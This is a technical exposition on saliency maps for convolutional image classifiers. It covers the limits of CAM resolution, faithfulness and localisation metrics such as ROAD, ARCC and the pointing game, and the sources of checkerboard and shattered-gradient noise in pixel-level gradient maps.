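Small shifts of an image can change even the predicted class. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, shifted ImageNet photographs at random by up to 16 pixels horizontally and vertically. ResNet-18 predicted the same class as before in 87.4% of cases. *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets* (2021) compares pixel-level saliency maps for U-nets before and after small shifts. It names zero-padding and max-pooling as the suspected causes of these networks' sensitivity to position.

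### Does a coarse map mean that the network has lost the position?

A network may distinguish positions more finely than its coarse class activation map shows. The last layer's cells are 32 pixels apart, so the network couldn't distinguish positions within a cell if it recorded position only through which cells respond. That assumption is weak.

ResNet-50's last layer has 49 cells, each with 2,048 channel values. That makes 100,352 values, about two-thirds as many as the 150,528 colour values in the photograph. CAM reduces them to 49 by taking a weighted sum of the channels in each cell. Suppose one channel responds to an ear on the left of a cell and another to an ear on the right, and both have the same weight for "cat". The two values together show which side the ear is on, but their weighted sum is the same either way.

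Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014), in *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, found evidence of such detail in a network trained only to classify images. The network was nearly identical to AlexNet, with 16 pixels between the cells of its later convolutional layers. They trained linear classifiers to recognise keypoints, such as a cat's left eye, from the channel values of a single cell. They then moved these classifiers around the true keypoint in one-pixel steps and recorded where the response was strongest. In many cases the strongest responses clustered more tightly than the 16-pixel spacing. The channel values of one cell must therefore change noticeably when the keypoint moves by less than a cell. The published plots cover only two keypoints, a cat's eye and nose, so it is unclear how general the effect is.

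An object detector can use a coarse grid in the same way. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced YOLO, which divides a 448-pixel image into 7×7 cells of 64 pixels each. For each cell, it predicts two candidate boxes and gives their centres as offsets within the cell, so a 7×7 grid can express positions much finer than its spacing. However, YOLO learns from the true boxes, which an image classifier never receives, and its fully connected layers can combine information from all the cells. Most of its errors are in placing boxes, and it has trouble with small objects in groups, such as flocks of birds.

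Position can survive even global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions and leaves no grid. Islam and colleagues placed small pictures in one of 49 squares on a black background and trained a ResNet-18, which ends with this pooling step, to identify the square. It was right every time. When they shuffled the channels after pooling, accuracy fell to 21%, so the network had used which channels responded to encode the position. However, the network was trained specifically for this task, and the experiment did not test whether it could distinguish positions within a cell.

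The argument therefore fails in general, though the position is sometimes lost. Yu and colleagues warn that if downsampling removes the signal of a small object, training is unlikely to recover it. A coarse map can't show whether this has happened.

Even if the channels contain precise position information, the class score may not depend on it. If it doesn't, a heatmap that explains the score should leave that information out. Decoders, which are networks that learn to recover detail from such features, can produce a sharper outline of the object, but the outline may include detail that did not affect the classification.

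### Does a cell describe the pixels beneath it?

Each cell's receptive field is much wider than the tile of the photograph directly beneath it, yet readers of an overlay also assume that the cell describes that tile. Two experiments show how misleading this assumption can be.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a VGG-16 classifier that could not use the bottom of the image. They removed the last max-pool and permanently set to zero the weights connecting the lower nine of the 14 rows of cells to the next layer. The receptive fields of the remaining five rows extend far down the image, so only the bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, had no effect on the class score. After training, the classifier still reached 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.5% without the restriction.

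They then made 200 test images with one animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the unusable strip. Grad-CAM highlighted the strip too. The map's norm (the square root of its summed squares) inside the strip averaged about 0.22 times its norm over the whole image. Six other methods ranged from 0.19 to 0.56. Grad-CAM highlights the strip because it gives each channel a single weight, which applies even to cells with no connection to the score.

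HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient, correctly left the strip blank. But it also blanked everything from pixel row 89 downwards, 61% of the image, even though rows 89 to 170 can affect the score through the receptive fields of the cells above them. HiResCAM's cell values were correct, and the error came from treating each cell as a patch of pixels. In ResNet-50, every cell enters the score with the same factor, so Grad-CAM can't highlight cells that are disconnected from the score, but the mismatch between cells and pixels remains.

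Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, studied networks that compare each cell of the last layer with learned examples of parts, such as a bird's wing, and then mark the best match with a box on the enlarged map. To test whether the match depends only on the pixels inside the box, they searched for small changes to the pixels outside it that would weaken the match as much as possible. With a ResNet-34 backbone, the peak response fell by 23.7% on average, and the new box had an average IoU of 0.76 with the old one. With VGG-16, the response fell by only 7.0%, which they attribute to its narrower receptive field.

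These changes were deliberately damaging, so the figures don't show how much the surroundings matter in ordinary photographs. The dependence also comes partly from training. When Sacha and colleagues trained the ResNet-34 version with masked images and a penalty for relying on pixels outside the box, the drop shrank to 1.7% without loss of accuracy.

One remedy, used in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), is to spread each cell's value over its receptive field, with more weight at the centre, instead of stretching the grid over the photograph. This shows more accurately which pixels a value may depend on, but it doesn't separate their effects.

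Padding causes the half-cell shift in ResNet-50's overlays. Lin, Lee and colleagues found that strided convolutions effectively use padding on only one side when the input has an even width (*Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, 2022). In ResNet-50, the resulting shifts total 16 pixels. If an overlay does not correct for this, a peak that is already 16 pixels off can end up 32 pixels from the evidence. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) avoids padding, so each cell corresponds exactly to one square patch of the image.

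### Small lesions in the retina

These limits matter in medical images, where the evidence may be only a few pixels wide. Gondal, Köhler and colleagues (2017), in *Weakly-Supervised Localization of Diabetic Retinopathy Lesions in Retinal Fundus Images*, used CAM to locate signs of diabetic eye disease. They trained their network only on labels for whole images. They removed two strides to get a finer grid, so a 512-pixel image gave a map of 32×32 cells with 16-pixel spacing. They tested it on 89 images in which four experts had marked the lesions. As a classifier, the network detected 93.6% of diseased eyes and correctly identified 97.6% of healthy ones.

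The percentage of lesions the map located depended strongly on lesion type. The table shows this percentage under a strict and a lenient criterion.

| Lesion | At least 50% overlap | At least one pixel of overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 72% | 91% |
| Soft exudates | 71% | 89% |
| Hard exudates | 47% | 87% |
| Small red dots | 21% | 52% |

The red dots are often only one or two pixels wide. Gondal and colleagues kept regions above 65% of the map's maximum. By the formula above, a single active cell then gives a region about 11 pixels wide, many times the size of the dot. Gondal and colleagues call the heatmaps "too coarse to highlight these small regions precisely" and also suspect that the network loses information about very small regions on the way to the last layer.

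The lenient criterion does not penalise a region for being too large, yet the map still missed about half of the dots. Some of these misses may be position errors, since a dot can lie 8 pixels from the nearest cell centre along each axis, outside an 11-pixel region. Other dots may have left no trace in the last layer, or the network may not have used them because larger lesions in the same eye were enough for the diagnosis. A better way of enlarging the map would not recover these other dots. Gondal and colleagues compare their result with an earlier method by Quellec and colleagues, which used a generalised form of backpropagation. It found 61% of the red dots, but with 10 false detections per image instead of 1.5.

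## How localisation and faithfulness are measured

Localisation is how well a map coincides with the object or region it should mark. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the network used for its output. The retina study measured localisation by comparing its heatmaps with lesions that experts had marked. A map that omits a marked lesion scores lower on this test even if the omission is faithful because the network never used that lesion.

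*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a faithful heatmap localises badly. Suppose that every X-ray with a tumour in a training set also has a small cross at the bottom. The classifier will learn to rely on the cross, so a faithful heatmap marks the cross and misses the tumour entirely. A map that marked the tumour would get a perfect localisation score but would be unfaithful, and a doctor who saw it would trust the classifier for the wrong reason.

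Sharper maps raise the same problem. If a new method draws a neat outline around a tumour, its localisation score will improve whether or not the classifier used the outline.

### Measures of localisation

Box localisation error starts from a box around the highlighted region of each map, drawn as Zhou and colleagues did it, and counts the images in which this box fits the true one badly:

$$E = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{IoU}(B_n, G_n) \ge 0.5\big]$$

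Here $B_n$ is the box from the map of image $n$, $G_n$ is the true box, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

A finer grid lowers this error mainly for small objects. In the earlier calculations, halving the spacing turned a 20-pixel object from a miss into a hit. The 160-pixel object was already a hit on the 32-pixel grid, with an IoU of 0.80, so a finer map could not improve its result. Boxes also ignore shape, so a map that follows a cat's outline gets the same box as a blob of the same width and height.

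The pointing game uses only the highest pixel of the map and counts a hit if that pixel lies on the object:

$$\mathrm{PG} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{hits} + \text{misses}}$$

The original version also accepts a peak up to 15 pixels from the object. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) drops this tolerance because it can reward coarse maps, and a simple geometric example supports that reasoning. Suppose the evidence is a single pixel at a random position and the nearest cell responds most strongly. On a grid with 32-pixel spacing, the peak lies within 15 pixels of the evidence in 69% of cases. With 16-pixel spacing, it is never more than about 11 pixels away, so every case counts as a hit and a finer map cannot score higher.

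Ties for the maximum also affect the score. If software copies each cell's value to every pixel in its tile, hundreds of pixels share the maximum. Quantus, a software library of such measures, counts a hit if any of these pixels lies on the object. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that picking one of the tied pixels at random removes most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP, which give every pixel in a segment of the image the same value. It also reports that averaging every map over cells of 16×16 pixels brought the leading methods' scores closer together.

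A variant called the energy-based pointing game uses the whole map, measuring the share of its total positive value that falls inside the object's box. In the earlier example of a 20-pixel object that activates one cell, 28% of the map's total lies inside the object after bilinear enlargement on a 32-pixel grid, and 74% on a 16-pixel grid. The measure needs no threshold and reflects this difference directly, but it still doesn't show whether the network used the whole object.

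All of these measures compare a map with the object. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) points out that this assumes the network relies only on what is inside the box, although networks also use the object's surroundings.

### The grid pointing game

One way around this problem is to build images in which the evidence for each class has a known place. The grid pointing game joins $n \times n$ photographs of different classes into one picture, usually 2×2. For each class in turn, it computes the share of positive attribution (the positive values of the map) that falls on the right photograph:

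$$\mathrm{GPG}_c = \frac{\sum_{p \in Q_c} M^+_p}{\sum_{p} M^+_p}$$

$Q_c$ is the part of the picture that shows class $c$, and $M^+_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, or zero if that value is negative. The denominator sums $M^+_p$ over the whole picture. A perfect map scores 1, and a uniform map scores $1/n^2$, or 0.25 on a 2×2 grid. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, so that each would contain strong evidence for its own class.

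The formula adds up all the values inside a quadrant, so moving them around within the quadrant doesn't change the score. A map that traces a dog precisely and a map that fills the dog's whole quadrant with a single value both score 1.

Coarse maps lose very little at the borders between quadrants. With 224-pixel photographs, each quadrant has 7×7 cells at ResNet-50's last layer. If every cell in one quadrant has the same value and the rest are zero, bilinear enlargement puts about 3.5% of the total in the neighbouring quadrants. A finer grid could recover at most that much in this case.

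A faithful map can still score low. In one grid, two breeds of dog occupied opposite corners, and features of one influenced the score of the other. Rao and colleagues therefore designed a stricter setting called DiFull. It sends each photograph through the backbone separately and gives each its own classification step, so the other quadrants cannot affect the class score and any attribution to them must be wrong. DiFull thus measures faithfulness, but only at the resolution of a quadrant.

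### Deletion and insertion

For ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels the network used, so most measures of faithfulness involve altering the image and recording how the class score changes.

Deletion replaces pixels with a reference value, such as grey or a blurred copy of the image, starting with those the map ranks highest. Insertion starts from the reference image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. If $x^{\text{del}}_q$ and $x^{\text{ins}}_q$ are the images after a fraction $q$ of the pixels has changed, and $f^c$ is the probability of class $c$, the scores are the areas under the two curves:

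$$D = \int_0^1 f^c\big(x^{\text{del}}_q\big)\,dq, \qquad I = \int_0^1 f^c\big(x^{\text{ins}}_q\big)\,dq$$

A good map has a low $D$, because the probability drops quickly, and a high $I$. Many papers report the difference $I - D$ and call it faithfulness.

The step size limits the detail these curves can show. Danese and colleagues use steps of 1%, which is 502 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, the area of a square about 22 pixels wide. The order of the pixels within a step doesn't affect the curve. In very large images, the relevant evidence can occupy less than 0.01% of the area and disappear in the first step, so they use steps that start very small and grow logarithmically for these images.

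The results also depend on the replacement value, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats its evaluation with two kinds of perturbation. A more basic objection is that a half-deleted photograph looks like nothing in the training set. The probability may fall for that reason, rather than because the deleted pixels were evidence for the class.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) tested how far fine detail alone can influence the scores. They generated 1,000 maps, each with one smooth blob at a random position. They then scattered each blob's pixels over the whole image, which kept the same values but added much more high-frequency content (rapid changes from pixel to pixel). Neither kind of map contains any information about the network. The table compares them with plain gradient maps.

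| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | μFidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the class score | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.390 |
| Random blob | 0.205 | 0.187 | 0.140 |
| Same pixels, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.310 |

The scattered pixels score nearly as well as the real gradient on deletion, probably because removing scattered pixels disturbs the network more than removing one patch does. Insertion clearly separates the gradient from both random maps. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that $I - D$ has no apparent bias, which is reasonable for the difference but not for deletion alone.

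Insertion may have the opposite bias. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion tends to favour broader maps in networks that label every pixel, but this finding may not carry over to classifiers.

### μFidelity

The last column of the table is μFidelity. The procedure picks a random set $S$ of pixels, sets them to a reference value and records how far the class score falls. It repeats this many times and computes the correlation between the fall and the total that the map assigned to the set:

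$$\mu F = \operatorname*{corr}_{S}\Big(\sum_{p \in S} M_p,\; f^c(x) - f^c(x_{\setminus S})\Big)$$

Here $M_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, and $x_{\setminus S}$ is the image without the set $S$. Some versions sample patches instead of single pixels and use only the map's total within each patch, so detail finer than a patch has no effect.

A map that contains no information about the network should score near zero. In Muzellec and colleagues' experiment, scattered random pixels scored 0.310, more than twice as high as random blobs and not far below the real gradient. They noticed the bias because FORGrad, their method for filtering high frequencies out of gradients, improved most other scores but hardly changed μFidelity.

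The size of the bias seems to depend on the set-up. Danese and colleagues also scored a random map, which got −0.050 on ResNet-50 and −0.043 on VGG-16, close to zero as expected. Still, a higher μFidelity for a more detailed map is weak evidence unless the study also reports the score of an equally detailed random map.

### Average Drop

Average Drop multiplies each pixel of the image by the map's value at that position, so that the highlighted parts stay visible and the rest goes dark. If $y_n$ is the class score for the full image and $o_n$ the score for the masked one, then

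$$\mathrm{AD} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\max(0,\; y_n - o_n)}{y_n}$$

Lower is better. (Domeniconi and colleagues print the masked score in the denominator, which may be a slip, since the result could then exceed 100%.)

A map can get a better (lower) Average Drop just by being wider, because a wider map uncovers more of the photograph, and this rarely lowers the class score. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except at a single pixel. Its Average Drop was 0.15% on VGG-16, compared with 66.42% for Grad-CAM, and 0.38% on ResNet-50, compared with 32.99%.

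Average Drop tends to penalise the tight fit that high-resolution methods aim for, because a finer map that follows the object closely hides more of the image than a blob does.

### ROAD

ROAD (Remove and Debias) is a more careful form of deletion. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to fix a problem in an earlier procedure, ROAR (Remove and Retrain). ROAR deletes the highest-ranked pixels from all the training images and trains a new network on what is left, so that deleted areas are no longer unlike the network's training data. If accuracy falls sharply, the pixels the map ranked highest were important.

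However, the new network can infer the class from which pixels were deleted. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, deleting the pixels that a good map highlights removes the object, but the position of the gap still gives the answer. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, and it reached almost 80% accuracy for one method's masks, compared with 85% for full images.

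ROAD makes the holes hard to detect by filling each deleted pixel with a weighted mean of its neighbours plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves for all of them together. This removes the need for retraining and cuts evaluation time by about 99%.

The new filling also made results more consistent. An evaluation can delete the most relevant pixels first or the least relevant first, and both orders should produce similar rankings of the methods. The correlation between the two rankings was about zero with a fixed filling colour and about 0.6 with the new filling.

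Domeniconi and colleagues combine both orders into one score:

$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\Big(f^c\big(x^{\text{least}}_k\big) - f^c\big(x^{\text{most}}_k\big)\Big), \qquad K = \{0.2,\, 0.4,\, 0.6,\, 0.8\}$$

One image is the photograph with the fraction $k$ of least relevant pixels removed, and the other is the photograph with the same fraction of most relevant pixels removed. A higher score is better. The smallest fraction, 20%, is 10,035 pixels of a 224-pixel image, about as many as ten cells of ResNet-50's last grid cover. An object 20 pixels on a side covers only 400. The first step removes the whole object whether the map marks exactly those 400 pixels or the ten cells around them, so the two maps' scores may barely differ. Smaller fractions would help distinguish them.

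ROAD also favours blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, smoothed existing maps without using the network or the image, so the smoothing could not add information about the network. Gaussian smoothing nevertheless improved the ROAD result in 78 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 76. Results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive, probably because its maps are already smooth.

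An experiment with ROAR suggests why. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 71% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. A network can infer scattered pixels from their neighbours, and ROAD itself fills in removed pixels this way. A speckled map therefore scores poorly on ROAD partly because of its texture. The same texture improves its score on deletion with a fixed colour and can improve it on μFidelity.

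The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) found that the measures ROAR, ROAD, insertion and deletion usually rank methods differently.

### Coloured shapes with known evidence

To find out which measures are reliable, Domeniconi and colleagues built images in which the evidence for the class is known. Each image shows one of six shapes (a filled or empty circle, square or triangle) on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shape's colour, size, angle and position are random, and some shapes are very small. All six classes use the same set of backgrounds, so the background can't help identify the class, and the test backgrounds don't appear in the training images. Four networks, including a ResNet and a ConvNeXt, reached about 99% accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues therefore treat the shape's pixels as the correct map.

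They produced maps with ten methods and compared each with the correct map by cosine similarity, which is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the two maps, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. Cosine similarity is sensitive to resolution. For the 20-pixel object in one cell, it rises from 0.67 to 0.89 when the spacing falls from 32 to 16 pixels. A good measure of faithfulness should therefore give high scores to maps with high similarity.

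They also tested trivial maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One of these, HalfCAM, is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. It fooled Average Drop, because a photograph at half brightness is still easy to classify. It also fooled ADCC, a composite that Poppi and colleagues had designed to resist such tricks:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coh}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Com}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{AD}}\right)^{-1}$$

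Coherency (Coh) is the correlation between a map and a second map computed on the masked image. Complexity (Com) is in effect the map's average value, and AD is Average Drop as a fraction. HalfCAM doesn't depend on the image, so its second map is identical and its Coherency is 1. Its Complexity is 0.5. If the class score doesn't drop, ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75, which is a good score for a map that contains no information about the image.

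Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop with ROAD and call the result ARCC:

$$\mathrm{ARCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coh}} + \frac{1}{1-\mathrm{Com}} + \frac{1}{\mathrm{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

ARCC is a harmonic mean, so one very low component pulls the whole score down. HalfCAM ranks nearly all pixels equally and its ROAD score is close to zero, so its ARCC is also close to zero.

Of all the measures tested on the shapes, ARCC had the highest correlation with similarity to the correct map. On FunnyBirds, a set of artificial bird pictures used to score explanations by removing body parts, ARCC and ROAD had about the same correlation. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both.

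ARCC's advantage over ROAD is that it depends on the values in a map as well as their order. When Domeniconi and colleagues took the eighth root of every value in one map, which spreads the highlighting without changing the order, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63. But this sensitivity also means that squaring the values, which adds no information either, would lower Complexity and could raise ARCC. This matters for RefineCAM, the high-resolution method from the same paper, because it multiplies maps together and is evaluated with ARCC.

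Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset lacks the variety of natural scenes and has no occlusion. Its backgrounds are deliberately uninformative, so it can't show how a measure performs on a network that relies on context. High accuracy shows that the network uses the shape, but it may not use every pixel of the shape equally, since the corners may be enough to tell a square from a circle. All the CAM-style maps came from the end of each network's first stage, where grids are finer, so the ranking of measures may not hold for the usual maps from the last layer.

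### Which measures can show that a finer map is better

| Measure | Finest detail it can register | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Box localisation error | edges of the box, mostly for small objects | depends on the threshold |
| Pointing game | position of one peak | tolerance and ties help coarse maps |
| Energy-based pointing game | edges of the box | penalises maps that include context |
| Grid pointing game | one quadrant | hardly any for or against detail |
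| Deletion | one removal step | favours scattered pixels |
| Insertion | one insertion step | may favour broad maps |
| μFidelity | one pixel or patch | can favour scattered pixels |
| Average Drop | one pixel | favours broad maps |
| ROAD | one removal step, often 20% of the image | favours smooth maps |
| ARCC | as ROAD, plus the map's average value | favours small highlighted areas |
| Cosine similarity to known evidence | one pixel | needs artificial images |

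Only the last of these can show directly that a finer map is a better explanation, and only where the assumption about the evidence holds. The energy-based pointing game and box localisation error can show that a finer map fits the object better, but the grid pointing game and Average Drop cannot support a claim about fine detail.

Deletion, insertion, μFidelity and ROAD could help show whether a finer map's extra detail reflects the network, given a suitable control. One such control is a copy of the finer map with its values shuffled at random within each cell of the coarse grid. The copy has the same total in every cell and is at least as speckled, but the positions of the values within each cell are meaningless. If the original scores clearly better than the copy, its fine detail contains information about the network. If the two score the same, the measure provides no evidence of such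 information, even if the map looks sharp.

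## Pixel-level gradient maps and the sources of their noise

A pixel-level gradient map for a 224×224 photograph has 50,176 values, about a thousand times as many as the 49 in a CAM-style map from ResNet-50. It needs no upsampling, because backpropagation continues to the pixels. The map usually looks speckled because neighbouring pixels have very different values. Part of the speckle comes from the same pooling and strides that make CAM-style maps coarse.

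### Gradient, Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient map shows the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel. Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour channel, and software usually displays the largest absolute value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a known weakness called gradient saturation, where a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a slope near zero because the score has levelled off.

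Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), changes how the backward pass handles ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation passes a slope through a ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive, since small changes elsewhere have no effect. An older method, deconvnet, passes on only positive slopes, whatever the input was. Simonyan and colleagues showed that deconvnet is otherwise equivalent to backpropagation. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains that Guided Backpropagation passes on a slope only where both the input and the slope are positive. The table shows the three rules for four cells.

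| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the ReLU | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Slope arriving from later layers | −1 | 4 | 5 | −3 |
| Backpropagation passes on | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvnet passes on | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided Backpropagation passes on | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The resulting map often looks like a clean line drawing of the object. But it is no longer a gradient, because the rule discards negative gradients at every ReLU, and with them much of the evidence against the class.

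Integrated Gradients deals with saturation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method, which compares the photograph $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the photograph, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S^c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

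Suppose a score depends on a single pixel as $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. The score rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, although the pixel alone determines the score. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the path from a baseline of 0 to $x = 2$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the pixel is assigned 2 · 0.5 = 1.

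That is exactly $f(2) - f(0)$, and the same holds for images with many pixels:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = S^c(x) - S^c(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It resembles CAM's exact breakdown of the class score, except that the parts are pixels instead of cells and the total is the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of images along the path, so completeness holds only approximately.

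### Where the extra values come from

Backpropagation enlarges the grid at each layer that shrank it in the forward pass, because it computes a gradient for every input cell of the layer. At a layer with stride 2, a 7×7 grid of gradients becomes a 14×14 grid. After five such steps in ResNet-50, the grid has 224×224 positions. Unlike bilinear interpolation, backpropagation fills in the finer grid using the network's filters and the photograph's activations in each layer.

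In ResNet-50, the gradient at the final feature map is the same in every cell of a channel, so it contains no information about position. Differences between pixels must therefore arise during backpropagation. They can come from which ReLUs are active and which positions win in the max-pool, both of which depend on the photograph. They can also come from strides and zero-padding, which are the same for every photograph, so even a detailed pattern gives no information about the picture if strides alone caused it.

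### Max-pooling sends the gradient to one position

Since only the largest value in a max-pooling window can affect the score, backpropagation sends the whole slope to its position and zero to the others. Take a 4×4 input and 2×2 windows with stride 2:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3 & 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 & 1 & 5 \\ 4 & 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 & 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If each of the four outputs has a slope of 4, the gradients for max-pooling and average-pooling are

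$$G_{\max} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G_{\text{avg}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both add up to 16, but max-pooling puts the whole total on a quarter of the positions. The zeros are correct, because slightly raising a value that isn't the maximum doesn't change the output. They are also fragile, because if the 2 in the second row rises to 3.1, it exceeds the 3 above it and the whole slope moves down by one position.

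A pixel's gradient sums contributions from many channels. Max-pooling selects different positions in different channels, so few pixels end up with a gradient of exactly zero, but the unevenness remains as speckle. VGG-16 has five max-pooling layers. ResNet-50 has only one, but its 3×3 windows overlap, so a single position can be the maximum in up to four windows and receive the gradient from each.

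### Strides produce a checkerboard

A strided convolution has no winners, but it uses some inputs more often than others. A filter that is three values wide and moves with a stride of 2 covers positions 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It touches positions 3 and 5 twice and the even positions once. If all the weights and all the output slopes are 1, the gradient along the row is 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so a 3×3 filter on a 7×7 input gives

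$$\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&2&1&2&1&1 \\ 1&1&2&1&2&1&1 \\ 2&2&4&2&4&2&2 \\ 1&1&2&1&2&1&1 \\ 2&2&4&2&4&2&2 \\ 1&1&2&1&2&1&1 \\ 1&1&2&1&2&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Away from the border, a quarter of the positions get 4, half get 2 and a quarter get 1. This forms a checkerboard pattern that does not depend on the input values.

For a row filter with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$, the gradient alternates between $b$ and $a + c$. It is uniform only if $b = a + c$, as with the weights 1, 2, 1, and ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition. Wider filters reduce the relative difference in counts. The 7×7 filter at the start of ResNet-50 touches positions alternately three and four times in each direction, so its counts range from 9 to 16. Coverage is more uneven in ResNet's shortcut connections where the grid shrinks, because they use a 1×1 filter with stride 2, which touches only one cell in four.

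A filter can cover every input equally often and still produce an uneven gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 2×2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1. With stride 2, it covers every input once, but one input in four gets a gradient of −1 and the others get 1. The same can happen with the 4×4 squares of ConvNeXt and the 16×16 patches of ViT, where the pattern would repeat every 4 or 16 pixels.

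Herdt and colleagues tried three remedies on strided convolutions. The first shifts the gradient by zero or one position along each axis and averages the four versions, which removes the checkerboard but may no longer explain the original network. The second averages four shifted forward passes, so that the altered network's accuracy can be checked. It lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 73.0% and ResNet-34's from 73.3% to 53.3%. The third replaces each strided convolution with bilinear downsampling between two newly trained convolutions, and with it ResNet-50 reached 76.1%.

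They measured the noise by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring values in the rescaled map. The retrained layers reduced it by an average of 31.5% for gradients at inner layers. A lower total variation shows only that a map is smoother, but the matching accuracy suggests that the network can do without the removed pattern.

### Shattered gradients

Networks without pooling can also have noisy gradients. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within a small region of possible images and jumps at the border to the next region, as *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) notes for a ResNet. In a deep network, a tiny change to the image can cross many such borders. Researchers call the resulting erratic gradients "shattered gradients".

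Suppose the slope of the score with respect to one pixel alternates between 12 and −8, switching each time the pixel brightens by 0.01. The score rises by 0.12 over one step and falls by 0.08 over the next, so its average slope over a visible change in brightness is about 2. The gradient map shows 12 or −8, depending on the pixel's exact brightness. Either value is correct for an invisibly small change but does not describe the effect of a visible one.

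*SmoothGrad* (2017) reports such behaviour in a real network. Along a short line between two images that a person cannot tell apart, the network classified every image correctly, but the slopes for a pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably.

The sudden jumps occur only with ReLU and similar functions. ViT and EfficientNet use smooth functions instead, so their gradients change continuously, though they can still change rapidly.

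### SmoothGrad

The same 2017 paper proposes a simple remedy, also called SmoothGrad. It adds random noise to the photograph, computes the gradient, repeats this $n$ times and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla S^c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tau^2)$$

In the example above, noise that spans several of the 0.01 steps would give an average close to 2. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses about 50 samples, with a noise level $\tau$ of 5% to 20% of the range of pixel values.

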